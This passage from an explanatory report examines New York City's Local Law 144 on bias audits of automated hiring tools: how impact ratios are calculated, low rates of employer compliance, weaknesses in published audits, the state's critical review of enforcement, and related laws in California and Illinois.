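### Tools that give scores

Some tools give each candidate a score, and the employer sets the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Each group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share for the highest-scoring group.

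Using the median can mislead because employers often set their cutoff well above it. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.33, but the employer would still publish 1.0. Both Indeed and the psychologists' society warned the department about this, but it kept the median.

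### What candidates are told

The employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, then wait ten days before using it. Some employers disliked the wait. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications in a year, said the wait would prolong staff shortages. The rules make the wait easier to manage by letting an employer post the notice on the jobs section of its website instead of contacting each applicant.

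Stoyanovich said at the hearing that the department had focused almost entirely on audits. She again asked for standard labels for candidates, this time both before the screening and after the result, but the final rules don't require them.

The law also requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". Under the rules, the employer must explain how to make the request but does not have to offer an alternative process. The New York Civil Liberties Union called this an empty protection. Disability law may still entitle some candidates to an accommodation, but employers can refuse anyone else who asks for another process.

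## What has happened under the law since July 2023, and have other places followed it?

Local Law 144 relies on outsiders to act on an audit's results, so it depends on employers publishing them. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and candidate notices as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports the findings for 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

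Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. The rates were similar among the 267 that were hiring in New York at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices. These rates may be too high, because the researchers' list included employers from an earlier search for posted audits. The count of notices could instead be too low, because the students did not apply for any jobs and would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

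### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders can't check. If no audit can be found, the employer might not use such software, or might give some other factor more weight than the software's score, which usually takes the tool outside the rules. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere hard to find on its website, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and a job seeker can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that have failed to.

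The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had missed. The other said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* likewise reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Polli wanted employers to choose better software, but an employer that goes back to reading résumés doesn't have to publish anything about its recruiters' bias.

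Employers with bad results also had a financial reason not to publish them. A company that used an unaudited tool for a year would face a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500, at $1,500 a day. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a low published impact ratio would help the plaintiff. Several auditors told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

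If employers mostly publish good results, the published audits will make the tools look better than they are. The figures fit that pattern. Only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those 13 were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. The auditors were giving an impression rather than a measurement, and Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove that employers held back bad results.

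None of the reports explained its numbers well enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply, and only three notices listed the types of data the tool used. One employer put a long disclaimer before its audit, stating its opinion that the law did not cover its tool.

### What the published audits show

The most complete collection of audits posted under the law comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024, because they knew of no central collection kept by the city. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. The reports contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

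In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios in 386. An audit that reports every group in the city's rules has 23 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits if the low ratios are spread out. The 2025 sample was also much bigger. All of its low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Sometimes the tool had favored white applicants, but more than half of the sets of results with a low ratio showed no clear pattern in which group did worse.

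The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 40/150, or about 27%, and the ratio would drop to 0.53. If the tool advanced them instead, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would rise to 1.2.

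When the researchers did this for the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for audits that employers and vendors sometimes presented as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

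Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The rules allow this when there is too little real data, but they set no requirements for what the test data must contain. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough random scores, an audit will find little bias however biased the tool is. In another case every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

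Audits that used real applicants had a different weakness. The rules let employers pool their data, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analysis. This may well be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue or whether it concerned the job she wants. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

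They also struggled to tell whether tools were getting fairer. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 were followed by one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for any tool still in use. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous report. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the two.

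Even the calculations varied between audits. The rules compare each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Auditors had apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. By late 2024, employers choosing a tool could consult a few dozen reports, if they could find them, but could not safely compare them.

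### The state's audit of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods more fully in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and has an interest in employers taking the law seriously.

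The state's auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's policies, and tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. In two years the department received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news item written with AI assistance.

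The state auditors then rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors who conducted them, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

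The department reviewed only employers that had made some effort to comply. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies in the review came from those lists. The review therefore left out any employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That June, its commissioner had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach" and noted that there had been few complaints.

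The point about resources is fair, and the Commission on Human Rights raised the same concern about itself in 2020. But a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when the hotline misdirects most callers. An applicant who never receives a notice also may not know that software rejected her, and so may have no reason to complain.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits and consult the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the state had identified. The process for finding violations was probably the most important of the three, because it was the best chance of reaching employers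 that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the department did have this power and rarely used it.

### Enforcement under Sam Levine

Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in early 2026 and became known for aggressive enforcement when he ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards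 regulation and protections* (October 2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing the city's existing laws.

It is unclear whether the department has ever fined anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. Timko and Schmidt write that the state found enforcement actions to be rare, with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problem, but they mention no fine. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 that higher penalties might be coming, but did not name anyone who had paid one.

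In May 2026 Council member Julie Won of Queens introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. According to Hoodline, the office would run an online complaint portal, reach out to the public and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties itself. The portal would help people whose calls are now misrouted, but would do less for applicants who don't know that a tool assessed them.

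### California's SB 1241

In early 2020, at about the time that Int. 1894 came before the New York City Council, California lawmakers introduced a bill that dealt with testing very differently. New York's bill made a bias audit a duty. California's SB 1241, the Talent Equity for Competitive Hiring Act, offered legal protection to employers whose tools had passed a test. The official digest in the California Legislature's *Discrimination in employment* describes this as a "presumption" about hiring and promotion decisions based on tests. Henry (2020), in *New California bill aims to eliminate racial and other biases in hiring*, gives the conditions. The state would treat a hiring technology as complying with anti-discrimination rules if:

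- a test before its release had found that it was unlikely to have an adverse impact (another term for disparate impact) by gender, race or ethnicity;
- a yearly review showed no adverse impact, or showed better hiring of underrepresented groups;
- the employer stopped using it if a review did find adverse impact.

Ordinarily, if an applicant shows that a tool rejects her group at a much higher rate, the employer has to justify the tool as job-related. The presumption in SB 1241 would probably have let the employer point to its test results, and the applicant would have had to overcome them. This would have suited pymetrics, which already tested its models before release and could have offered clients some legal protection along with the software.

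Whether Polli supported the bill is less clear. Her remarks to California Black Media were about her product. "Before we release the technology, we look at the outcomes and audit it," she said, adding that the company's scores reduced the effect of employers' own biases. Henry presents pymetrics as an example of the technology that lawmakers hoped to encourage, but does not say that Polli or the company backed SB 1241.

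There is a strong case against such a presumption. Bommasani and colleagues' findings on pymetrics show that a tool can pass a test before release and still fail the four-fifths rule with real applicants. The yearly review might have caught such failures, but people who applied before the first review would have faced a presumption based on the earlier test alone. The conditions also left out age and disability. Unless the bill limited its protection to the groups tested, an older applicant could have faced a presumption based on a test that didn't cover age. Civil rights groups feared that New York's audit would be a rubber stamp, but that audit, unlike the presumption, gave employers no formal protection from a lawsuit.

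Reggie Jones-Sawyer, one of the bill's co-authors, preferred to let companies try the technology voluntarily. He told Henry that a mandate "could sabotage us before we get out of the gate". SB 1241 did not become law.

### Audit laws and broader duties elsewhere

When New York's bill passed, Polli and the bill's critics both expected other places to copy it. Illinois and California have since adopted rules on AI in employment, but neither requires a yearly published audit. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and explicitly ban using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The public in Illinois still gets no impact ratios to examine.

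California's employment regulations apply to these tools the state's discrimination law, including its protections for age and disability. They don't require an impact assessment, as DCI Consulting (2026) notes in a guide for employers. In an impact assessment, which is broader than a bias audit, a company describes what a system is for, what harm it might do and how the company will limit that harm. The assessment may or may not include statistics about different groups.

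AB 2930, a 2024 California bill that also did not become law, shows what such a duty could involve. It would have required developers to assess an automated decision tool before offering it to users and every year afterwards. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the assessments covered whether a less discriminatory method was available, whether accommodations could overcome the tool's accessibility limits, and how anyone had checked that the tool measured what it was supposed to. Several critics of the New York law had asked for much the same things in 2020 and 2021. But a written assessment can be harder for an outsider to check than a selection rate.

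Enacted AI laws in the United States remain "limited in number and reach", according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), which calls Local Law 144 the first of its kind in the country. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that legislators who still want to require audits have employers send each one to a public agency, which would post them all in one place. They also recommend that employers keep old audits online, use a standard machine-readable format and identify the version of the tool, and that auditors test for bias against more groups. Such a collection would be much closer to the "public scoring" that Polli said was missing in 2021 than the reports now scattered across New York employers' websites.
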